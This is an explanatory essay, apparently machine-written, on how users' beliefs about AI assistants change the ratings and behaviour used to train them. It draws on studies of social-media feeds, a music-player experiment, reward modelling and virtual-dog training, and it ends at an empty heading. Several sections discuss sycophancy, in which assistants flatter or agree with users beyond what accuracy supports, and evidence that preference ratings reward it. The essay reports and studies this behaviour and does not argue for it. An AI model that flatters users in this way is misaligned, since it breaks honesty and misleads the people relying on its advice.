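# How users' folk theories of AI assistants change the feedback that trains them

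## Folk theories, flattery and the feedback that trains assistants

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, is a chatbot that a company builds on a large language model and trains to help users. Part of the training draws on human reactions, such as which of two answers a person preferred or whether a user pressed the thumbs-up button. Users form their own explanations of why an assistant behaves as it does, which researchers call folk theories, whether right or wrong. If a folk theory changes how people react to an assistant, it could in principle change later assistants.

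Suppose a job applicant pastes her cover letter into ChatGPT, which calls it compelling. She then pastes in a friend's letter, which she knows is weak, and gets much the same praise. She concludes that the assistant flatters everyone, probably to keep them subscribing.

She can change her prompt, saying that a stranger wrote the letter and asking for the worst things about it. She can change how she rates, for instance by giving a thumbs-down to a gushing answer whose advice was good, because she wants less gushing in future. Or she can complain in the chat and, if that doesn't help, take her letters elsewhere. The thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement on an answer. The reworded prompt, the complaint and the departure are implicit feedback, behaviour from which a company can infer whether she is satisfied. She might also carry on as before and privately discount the praise,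 in which case her chat logs look just like those of a satisfied customer.

There is some evidence on how common these responses are when assistants go wrong in general. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university. Of these, 32 described repeatedly rewording their prompts, 25 described losing trust, and 22 had given up on the assistant for particular tasks while keeping it for others. The paper lists fourteen coping strategies, and pressing a rating button is not among them. The students were mostly thinking of invented facts and misread requests rather than flattery, and perhaps people don't think to mention a button in an interview. But if the pattern holds, most dissatisfaction reaches a company as implicit feedback.

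### Where the idea of folk theories comes from

The idea that ordinary users hold theories about algorithms, and act on them, comes mostly from research on social media. Facebook's News Feed uses an algorithm to choose which of their friends' posts people see. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied whether users knew this. They recruited 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and built a tool that showed each person's feed next to everything their friends had posted. Twenty-five of the 40 had not known that Facebook left anything out. Some of them had assumed that a friend whose posts they didn't see had left Facebook, or did not feel close enough to share things with them.

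The participants who did know about the algorithm were already acting on what they believed about it. One avoided interacting with certain people so that their posts would disappear. Eslami and colleagues e-mailed all the participants two to six months after the interviews and report that 83% of the 30 who replied had changed how they used Facebook. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, either through the feed's settings or by treating friends' posts differently. Some had become more selective about what they liked, because a like would affect what they saw later. Others now liked posts they would once have scrolled past, so that they would keep seeing a friend's posts, and one participant quit Facebook.

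These self-reports are fairly weak evidence. The e-mail asked people whether they had changed anything and gave two examples, liking more posts and switching to the "Most Recent" view, and the answers were close to those examples. There was no comparison group. The numbers also don't quite add up, since the paper elsewhere counts nine respondents who had changed nothing, which would make the share 70%. Even so, the kind of change matters for anyone who learns from likes, because a like from one of these users is now partly an instruction to the algorithm as well as a sign that they enjoyed the post.

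A second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016), describes ten folk theories collected from interviews with 40 users and reports that people made plans that depended on their theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* recounts the habit that gave the paper its title. One user would like a post because they enjoyed it, then hide it because they didn't want to hear about the subject all the time. A system that treated the hiding as a sign of dislike would have misinterpreted it.

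Not every theory gave users a way to influence their feeds, though. When asked how they would take control of their feeds, participants drew on only two of the ten theories: that interacting with someone brings more of their posts, and that the settings decide what appears. Eight participants could think of nothing to do. Some believed that Facebook was all-seeing and unknowable, or that it picked posts at random, and neither belief suggests anything a user could change. Theories about assistants probably differ in the same way. Users who think an assistant flatters everyone might simply ignore the praise, while users who think it flatters because people give flattery a thumbs-up might change how they rate its responses.

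A theory does not have to be true to change behaviour. Quartz also describes a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton of Michigan State University. Some people thought of a thermostat as a switch that holds a temperature, which is roughly correct. Others thought of it as a valve that lets out more heat the further it is turned. The valve theory was wrong, but the people who held it used less energy in some cases.

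Later work tends to borrow its definition of folk theories from *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017), a study of how Twitter users reacted to a false report. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one that an algorithm would sort by relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, and DeVito and colleagues analysed 102,827 of their tweets, coding about 10,000 by hand and training classifiers to label the rest. They define folk theories as intuitive, informal theories that people develop to explain what a technological system does or what will come of it, and that guide how people react to the system. An opinion about consequences can therefore be a folk theory even if it includes no mechanism, so the job applicant's suspicion about subscriptions qualifies.

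Only about a fifth of the tweets voiced a theory, and about seven in ten of those theories were vague, saying little more than that an algorithm was coming and would spoil things. More specific theories tended to go with more specific complaints. For example, 69% of the hand-coded tweets that accused Twitter of a cash grab also voiced the theory that Twitter itself would decide what people saw. The timeline change never arrived as described, so people were reacting to a belief and not to anything the system had done. But the study looked only at tweeting and did not follow what people later did on the site. DeVito and colleagues also point out that people who already disliked the change may have invented a theory to fit. An assistant's user might likewise find its tone grating first and settle on a motive afterwards.

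Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, applies the term to language models and notes that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories just as lay users do. One misconception on Lin's list is that an assistant learns during a chat, but training stops before the model goes into service. If the job applicant tells ChatGPT to stop flattering her, her words stay in the conversation and may affect the next answers. Some products also keep a separate memory, but the model itself stays the same. The company may reuse the logs for later training, so her complaint can affect the model's training, but only much later and only if the company selects it.

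### What counts as flattery

The technical term for her complaint is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what accuracy or good advice supports. Telling someone that a good letter is good is not sycophancy, because the praise is accurate. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o for being too flattering.

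Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and separates deference to a user's position (a factual claim, an opinion) from deference to the user as a person (their talent, their feelings). Most of the research is about positions. Forty-four of the papers cover models dropping a correct answer in favour of the user's error, and only twelve cover open praise of the user's abilities or character. A model's ranking can depend on which kind is measured. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least on one that looks at validation in personal advice. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, though they disagreed about whether softened criticism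 or a warm tone should count. Users who complain of flattery often mean the person-directed kind, which is studied less.

### From a judgement to a changed model

The standard way to train an assistant on human reactions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions, and then collects human judgements. In the classic version, a paid rater or a user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

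Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, for how good the answer is. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians had long used to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

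The chance that someone picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights (the numbers that determine what it produces) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person has to look at these answers. The developer can use thumbs-up ratings of single answers in much the same way, by training a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up and using that prediction as a score.

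The formula has no term for the rater. It treats each choice as a measure of the answers' quality, with some random noise, whatever the rater believes about the assistant's motives. In an invented example, two answers are equally good, but one is warm and the other plain. A rater with no suspicions picks the warm one half the time. A rater who suspects flattery takes a point off for warmth and picks it 27% of the time. If half the raters are of each kind, the warm answer wins about 38% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits this result will score it roughly 0.47 below the plain one. The problem is general. The lower score is attached to the answer itself and applies to all users, and the choices alone don't show whether the answer was worse or the raters were wary.

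The formula also leaves out strategic feedback, which people give partly to change what a system does later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) report finding such behaviour in experiments with a music player, where people used the like button differently depending on what they had heard about its effect.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were among the first to examine closely whether judgements of this kind reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model with the same form as Bradley-Terry, but with a weighted sum of the features in place of the difference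 in scores. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Training against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate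 answers reduced two of the three kinds they measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings cannot be the whole cause.

More recent work suggests the effect is smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets for how far they validated what the user had said. They took the share of comparisons in which the more validating answer was preferred and subtracted the share in which the less validating one was. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where visitors vote between models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which drew annotators from five countries). Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Where users had made a wrong moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points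 in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

That last contrast counts against the idea that a judgement reflects only the quality of an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference also depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what kind of judgement they are asked to make. A rater's folk theory could also influence it, but this is a guess for now, because neither Bhattacharjee and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues looked at what the raters believed about the assistant.

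### What companies do with ratings and chats

Much of the data in these studies came from paid raters or from visitors to a voting site. The job applicant's behaviour matters only if a company can use what ordinary customers do, and the published policies allow that. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version), ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Users who have opted out can still press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and ChatGPT's feedback form carries a notice that OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train its models. Organisations that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface share their evaluation and fine-tuning data with the company only if they choose to.

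Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. If a user's settings allow it, Anthropic may use entire conversations to improve its models, along with custom styles and preferences. It excludes "incognito" chats even if the user has agreed to the use of other chats. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation.

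A rating can arrive with the prompt that produced the answer and any complaint that followed, which gives a developer more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone. But a folk theory could change this data by leading the people who hold it to opt out. People who distrust a company's motives may be more likely to do so, and their reworded prompts and complaints would then be missing from the training data.

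These policies set out what companies may do, but not how much any particular thumbs-down counts, and "improve" covers more than training. A company can also use reactions for product testing, in which it gives two finished versions of an assistant to different groups of users, compares their ratings or how often they return, and releases the version that does better. Such a test doesn't change any model's weights. Users' reactions help the company choose between existing models, whereas in training they help shape a new one. A suspicious user could influence the outcome of either process, but evidence that a company tests on user ratings is not evidence that it trains on them.

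### From belief to model

The job applicant's theory can affect a later assistant through training only if her belief changes her behaviour, that behaviour changes the data the developer uses, and the changed data produces a different model.

A user's belief that an assistant flatters her can fail to affect its training at several points. She may enjoy the flattery anyway. She may respond in ways that leave no record, or that the developer misreads, as when her thumbs-down for gushing also counts against the good advice in the same answer. Her reaction may be used in a product test and never in training. If it does reach a reward model, ratings from users who like the praise or never noticed it may outweigh hers. Some of the judgements will not come from people, and in 2023 Anthropic was already training Claude 2's reward model partly on preferences from another AI system.

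## A music-player experiment: people use the like button differently when told how it is used

On a real platform, it is hard to tell whether users' beliefs about an algorithm change their behaviour, because users who behave differently also get different recommendations, which they then react to. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a music player that played random songs to everyone. They varied only what they told people about how the player learned.

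### Naive and strategic users

The experiment starts from a model of two kinds of user. In each round a platform shows a piece of content, Z, such as a song or a video. The user responds with a behaviour, B, such as listening to the end or pressing like. U(Z, B) is how much the user benefits from that response at the time.

A naive user does whatever is best right now:

choose B to maximise U(Z, B)

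A strategic user expects to be on the platform for T rounds, and believes that some algorithm, A, turns her past behaviour into future recommendations. She chooses a policy (a rule for how to respond to each piece of content) with the total in mind:

choose a policy to maximise E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

E is the expected value, which she works out from her beliefs about A. Those beliefs can be wrong, so a user with a completely mistaken folk theory can still be strategic in this sense. If T is 1, she has no future to plan for and behaves just like the naive user.

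Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but doesn't click on it, because she thinks a click would fill her feed with cats and she likes most other videos more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cat video is worth 2 points to her and the average video in her usual mix is worth 3. If she is right about the feed, clicking gives her 2 points in every round, while scrolling past gives her nothing in the first round and 3 in each later one. Over ten rounds, she gets 20 points by clicking and 27 by scrolling past. Over two rounds, she gets 4 by clicking and 3 by scrolling past. If she thinks the platform counts likes but ignores viewing time, she can expect 29 points over ten rounds by watching the video without liking it.

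She likes cat videos equally in all of these cases, but her feedback is strategic, so the reaction the platform records depends on her theory and on how far ahead she is thinking.

The model suggests two tests of whether users are strategic. Strategic users should behave differently depending on how the algorithm is described to them and on whether they expect recommendations later, while naive users should behave the same regardless.

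### The experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, after dropping those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip and restart songs or jump around within them. The sessions drew on 196 chart songs in 16 genres.

At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that they were testing an algorithm for music discovery, which would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. (An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues mentions that the first half did get their recommendations, three each.)

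The first session was a warm-up in which everyone was told to use the player as they would Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, a third of the participants read the same instruction again. Another third read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the rest read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song.

People who thought that likes and dislikes counted most rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who thought that listening time counted most rated 6.4. The paper's abstract gives this as 1.9 times as many, though the two averages make it closer to 1.8. Because the two groups held opposite theories, the gap between them is larger than the effect of either theory alone. Compared with people who heard nothing about how the algorithm learned, and after adjusting for warm-up behavior, the likes group rated 2.9 more songs and the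 listening-time group 3.0 fewer. The share of people who rated at most one song also changed, from 15% of those who heard nothing to 4% of the likes group and 23% of the listening-time group.

The drop in the listening-time group is probably the more interesting result, since nobody had told them not to use the buttons. They seem to have already believed that likes matter, presumably from using Spotify and similar services, and then decided that likes now mattered less.

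Listening time changed much less. A strategic listener who thinks that time counts should spend longer on songs she wants more of and cut the others short, so her listening times would vary more. The differences went in that direction, but they were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The promise of recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spend roughly a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these people were hurrying to give the algorithm more to learn from. An analysis in the paper's appendix partly supports this. When its estimates are converted to percentages, people who expected recommendations rated about 54% of the songs they heard and the others about 50%, which is not a reliable difference. The likes group rated about 65% and the listening-time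 group about 39%. So the promise mostly led people to get through more songs, while the theory about likes changed how likely they were to rate each one.

However, these figures add likes and dislikes together, so they show that people changed how often they rated songs, but not that anyone rated a song differently from how they felt about it. Someone who honestly rates more songs gives an algorithm more data about the same tastes, whereas the cat-video user gives it misleading data. The evidence for misleading ratings comes mainly from what people said afterwards.

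### What people said about their own platforms

After the experiment, people answered a survey question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described strategic behaviour on the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. An answer counted as strategic only if it showed that the person expected their actions to affect later recommendations and changed their behaviour because of it.

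Some of the answers describe ratings that don't reflect what the person liked. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing more punk, explaining that "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others don't give a thumbs-up to songs they enjoy, so that their feed doesn't fill up with similar artists. One YouTube user likes and dislikes things more or less perversely, to avoid being pigeonholed.

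The 47% figure is imprecise because ChatGPT did the sorting, in ten separate sessions whose results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. A single session could easily have put the share at 30% or 65%. The question was also leading, since it offered two examples of strategic behaviour, liking a song to get similar ones and avoiding an advert to prevent more of them. But *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey that asked about strategic behaviour more directly and found even more of it. Of the 100 platform users surveyed, 68 said they had deliberately interacted with something to change their own recommendations, and 62 said they had deliberately avoided interacting with something for the same reason. Neither survey result shows how often people do this, since someone who once liked a song to change their recommendations counts the same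 as someone who does it every day.

### Were participants just being helpful?

The experiment's results might reflect experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers want and do it. Someone who reads that the algorithm gives more weight to likes might take this as a request to press like more often. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, though some of their arguments are better than others.

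The best evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers is that they changed behaviour their instructions never mentioned. The listening-time group used the like button less, and people who expected recommendations made 6.9 more clicks on other controls, such as pause and back. The earlier draft included clicks on like and dislike in that figure, which would have made it partly a repeat of the rating result. The later version leaves them out and still finds a difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a participant who wanted to please, and who had just read that listening time mattered, might concentrate on timing and forget about the buttons. Cen and colleagues also cite the change in how varied people's listening times were as a significant effect, although it was not significant after their own correction.

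They also point out that the promise of recommendations didn't reveal how the algorithm worked, and that each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, so participants would have had trouble guessing what the researchers were comparing. This seems right, but the two versions differed in more than the promise. "We are testing a music discovery algorithm" might suggest, even to someone who doesn't care about the recommendations, that a good participant should browse widely and react to a lot of songs.

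Cen and colleagues' last argument is that a wish to please is unlikely to vary with age the way the responses did. People under 35 responded to the promise mainly by skipping more, and older people mainly by rating more. I think this is weak evidence, because only the difference in skipping was statistically significant, and younger and older people may have different ideas of what a helpful participant does.

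One result counts against the strategic explanation. The descriptions of how the algorithm works changed people's ratings by about the same amount whether or not they expected to get recommendations. If people rate songs to get better recommendations, the descriptions should have mattered most to those who expected some, since the others had nothing personal to gain by teaching the algorithm. Cen and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that participants relied on assumptions from the music services they already use. A wish to be helpful would produce the same pattern. However, the estimates are imprecise enough that a fairly large difference between the two groups could have gone undetected.

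So the experiment is good evidence that people use a button differently depending on how they believe it works, and weaker evidence that they do so to improve their own recommendations. The first finding may be enough to cause trouble for a company that trains on ratings, because the change in behaviour ends up in the data whatever the motive. Real products also contain cues about what a button does, such as the training notice on ChatGPT's feedback form. The motive matters more for predicting what people will do when they have little to gain.

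### From a personal feed to a shared assistant

Cen and colleagues did not study AI assistants, so applying their results to ChatGPT or Claude is an inference. The biggest difference between the music player and an assistant is what users get in return for giving feedback.

On a platform with a personal feed, strategic behaviour can quickly change what a user sees. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested this on TikTok with copies of an account that had been watching cooking videos. Copies that signalled disinterest, explicitly or through their behaviour, got fewer cooking videos than copies that kept watching. After explicit signals, the share of cooking videos was not significantly different from that on an account with no personalisation. Fifteen further runs across three topics also showed reductions for both kinds of signal.

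A thumbs-down on an assistant's answer usually works differently. It may join millions of other ratings and help train a model that comes out months later and serves everybody. Suppose that less gushing would be worth 100 points a year to each user, and that the company weighs a million ratings equally. One rating then moves the outcome about a millionth of the way, which is worth 0.0001 points a year to the person who gave it. In the model above, a user's later rounds hardly depend on what she does now, so a self-interested strategic user has almost no reason to behave differently from a naive one and may not bother to rate at all.

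Companies do little to make up for this. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with eBay, reviews how 32 generative AI products collect feedback. Common problems included hard-to-find buttons, unclear wording and little attention to what users get out of giving feedback. The paper also cites an analysis by Cooper and Zafiroglu, who found that ChatGPT's feedback interface encourages quick ratings of performance and discourages users from discussing problems or giving input together.

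People seem less strategic when the benefit goes to others. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 92 of the 100 users thought their interactions affected their own recommendations, and 57 thought their interactions affected other people's. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to change their own feed, but only 20 had done so to change someone else's. Most of those 20 wanted to promote creators or sources they liked or supported.

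But in the model, users' incentives depend on the algorithm they believe in. If someone thinks that her thumbs-down trains her own copy of ChatGPT, she has the same incentive as a Spotify listener, even if she is wrong. Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, often talk this way. According to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), they describe training a bot through the quality of their own replies, or by editing what it wrote. They may be partly right, since the edited text stays in the conversation. Other people know or guess that users share one AI model. Some ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) think that everyone's interactions shape it.

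Users who believe that could try to coordinate. Fedorova and colleagues think one person trying to boost a kind of content is unlikely to have much effect on a large platform, but they prove that in some circumstances a group can improve recommendations for users whose tastes the system would otherwise miss. They also simulated this by training a small language model to recommend young-adult novels, using data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. When fans of the most popular books added some niche titles to their records, readers with niche tastes got better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the simulated campaign included 80% of those fans, far more than a real campaign is likely to attract.

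Even without a personal incentive, people might rate strategically because they care about other users. In the example above, each user of the future model gains 0.0001 points from one rating, so if there are a million users, the total benefit is back up to 100 points. This is similar to a common argument for voting, that one vote is very unlikely to matter but would matter to a lot of people if it did.

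Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested a similar effect with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants received offers from an AI or from another person. Those who were told that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than a control group did. In the second experiment, one group expected to face the AI in a later session, while another knew that only other people would face it. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no significant difference between them.

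This suggests that people will give up a little money to train an AI for strangers. Participants received 5% of the payout from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents. Unlike the control group, the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about training in every round, so some of the effect might come from feeling watched. Treiman and colleagues also note that people may have trained the AI well for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. Participants had no reason to think that their choices were a few among millions.

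Another result makes the missing personal incentive look less important. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited people to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept playing the same way, which the researchers interpret as a habit. Habit would also fit the music experiment, where people adjusted their ratings even though they had no recommendations to gain. If strategic rating is partly a habit, people who have spent years managing their feeds on Spotify or TikTok may bring it to an assistant, whether or not it helps them there.

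## Training a virtual dog: feedback depends on what the trainer thinks of the learner

The listeners in the music experiment changed their ratings because of what they thought the buttons did. Ratings can also depend on what people think the learner has been doing so far. The clearest test comes from robotics, where researchers hoped ordinary people could train machines with praise and criticism. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog. The workers tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly before and to criticize the same step if it had not. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, where the policy is the learner's usual way of choosing what to do in each situation.

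### The experiment

The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. MacGlashan and colleagues told the workers that earlier training had left their dog bad, alright or good at the task, and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green, alright dogs avoided it but took a roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided it.

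After every step, the worker rated the dog on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats. The researchers coded the ratings from −50 to 50, with zero for doing nothing. Each dog made the trip three times. Its moves followed a script, so the ratings had no effect on them, and on the third trip every dog took the roundabout route. Only the first two trips differed between the conditions. These are the ratings for the first step of the third trip:

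| Condition | First two trips | Third trip | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings in the improving condition differed significantly from those in each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many workers took part, so it is hard to tell how precise the averages are. The workers also disagreed a lot. In the improving condition, half gave the step 24 or more, but the mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged below zero.

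Researchers had already noticed that people give less praise as training goes on, but the trainers could have been getting tired. Tiredness might bring ratings closer to zero, but it wouldn't turn criticism into praise. A contrast effect is harder to rule out, since a mediocre step may look good to anyone who has just watched two bad trips. A condition in which a different dog made the bad trips would have helped to show whether trainers were responding to the contrast or judging the learner.

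### Rating an action against the learner's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback is similar to a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is how well things should turn out if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is how well they should turn out if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the learner normally does.

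Suppose walking through the green is worth 0 points, the roundabout route 6 and the shortest route 10 (these numbers are invented). If a dog always walks through the green, V is 0, so the roundabout route has an advantage of +6. If the dog always takes the shortest route, V is 10 and the roundabout route has an advantage of −4. A suboptimal action can therefore deserve praise early in training and criticism later.

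The advantage of the best action also shrinks as the dog learns. If the dog takes the shortest route half the time and walks through the green the other half, V is 5 and the shortest route has an advantage of +5. Once the dog takes the shortest route 90% of the time, V is 9 and the advantage is only +1.

The workers' ratings fit this only loosely. A steady dog that takes the roundabout route again is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but it got the harshest average rating of the three. Perhaps the workers were losing patience with it, or were partly judging it against the route it should have taken. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) report a similar mismatch in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Their trainers gave smaller rewards for correct steps as a virtual dog improved, but were still rewarding those steps after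 it had performed perfectly for seven "game days", when the advantage would be zero. People seem to judge by a mix of relative and absolute standards.

### Why this breaks algorithms that expect a fixed score

One earlier algorithm, TAMER, learns to predict the rating a trainer would give each action in each situation, and then usually takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This works if trainers keep rating an action the same way. But if they give less praise as the learner improves, the predicted rating falls for the behaviour they wanted.

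MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used a rapid series of rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it stayed still, as they had intended. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. Suppose the robot had predicted a rating of 10 for staying and 6 for moving. A reward of 1 is lower than the predicted 10, so the estimate for staying drops. If it drops below 6, the robot moves. The researchers designed this case to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary training.

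Their alternative is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In a standard actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one went than expected. COACH uses the human trainer as the critic. After each rating, f, it changes the learner's parameters, θ, as follows:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

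π(s, a) is the probability that the learner picks the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability, and α controls the size of the change. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from gaining an edge merely because the trainer rates them more often. With COACH, even a small reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

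MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the algorithms in simulation, running each combination of algorithm and feedback type 99 times. When the feedback was exactly the advantage function, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts at the task. When each action had a fixed score, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. So which algorithm works better depends on how people give feedback.

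A trainer would have to know the learner's policy to give exactly the right feedback for COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that, in practice, trainers estimate the policy by watching the learner. Folk theories could matter here because a trainer with a mistaken idea of the learner will subtract the wrong V.

COACH can still learn correctly despite some mistakes of this kind. Suppose a trainer thinks a good dog is a bad one and so rates every action 10 points too high. The probabilities of the dog's actions have to add up to one, so they can't all rise together, and on average the extra points cancel out. Learning becomes noisier but still moves the dog's behavior in the right direction on average. This works only if the error is the same for every action in a given situation and the ratings preserve the differences between actions.

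### The same answer from an assistant, with two different expectations

The dog experiment involved no language model, so the following is only an illustration. Two users paste the same cover letter into an assistant and get the same balanced answer, which praises the structure and criticises two weak paragraphs. Both users value a gushing answer at 2 points, the balanced answer at 6 and a thorough critique at 9.

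The first user thinks the assistant flatters everyone, so she expects a gushing answer. The balanced answer is 4 points better than she expected, and she gives it a thumbs-up. The second user has heard that the assistant is candid, so he expects a thorough critique. The same answer is 3 points worse than he expected, and he gives it a thumbs-down.

A reward model trained on these two ratings would learn that the balanced answer pleases half of users. That would misrepresent what the two raters want, since both prefer the balanced answer to a gushing one and would like a thorough critique even more.

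Showing the two users both answers side by side would help. Each user subtracts their own expectation from both answers, so both users would still rate the balanced answer 4 points higher than the gushing one. But the comparison wouldn't help with raters who mark down warmth itself because they suspect flattery.

Some evidence from games suggests that comparisons help. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who had rated game-playing agents in real time. These people often gave similar behaviour very different scores, which Ji and Chen attribute to expectations that changed during training, although inattention could have contributed. They turned the scores into comparisons, using only pairs of ratings from the same five seconds, when a person's standards have had little time to change. When the original feedback was good, agents trained on the comparisons outperformed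 those trained on the raw scores.

A thumbs-up button also doesn't record differences in the size of the feedback, which COACH needs. The first user would give a thumbs-up to both the balanced answer (+4) and a thorough critique (+7), so her ratings would not show that she prefers the critique. If the company made the assistant more candid but she still thought of it as a flatterer, she would keep approving of balanced answers even though they were now worse than its usual ones.

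### How this differs from strategic feedback

People give strategic feedback with its later effects in mind, but they can give policy-dependent feedback without planning anything. The first user might press thumbs-up because she is pleasantly surprised, without thinking about how the company will use it. Policy-dependent feedback is therefore more likely than strategic feedback to affect a shared assistant, because users have little incentive to rate strategically when many others are rating too, but they can still be pleasantly surprised.

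The same rating can be both, however. Professional animal trainers learn to reduce their praise on purpose as the animal improves. The workers in the dog experiment also knew they were supposed to be training something, so the experiment doesn't show how people rate when they don't intend to teach.

Ho and colleagues had workers train several kinds of virtual learner, some of which were built only to collect as much reward as possible. These learners began going round in circles, because that brought more reward than finishing the task. The workers could have stopped this by cutting the rewards for steps along the way, but they showed no sign of doing so. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate that a step was right or wrong, and expect the learner to understand this.

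### When the trainer is wrong about the learner

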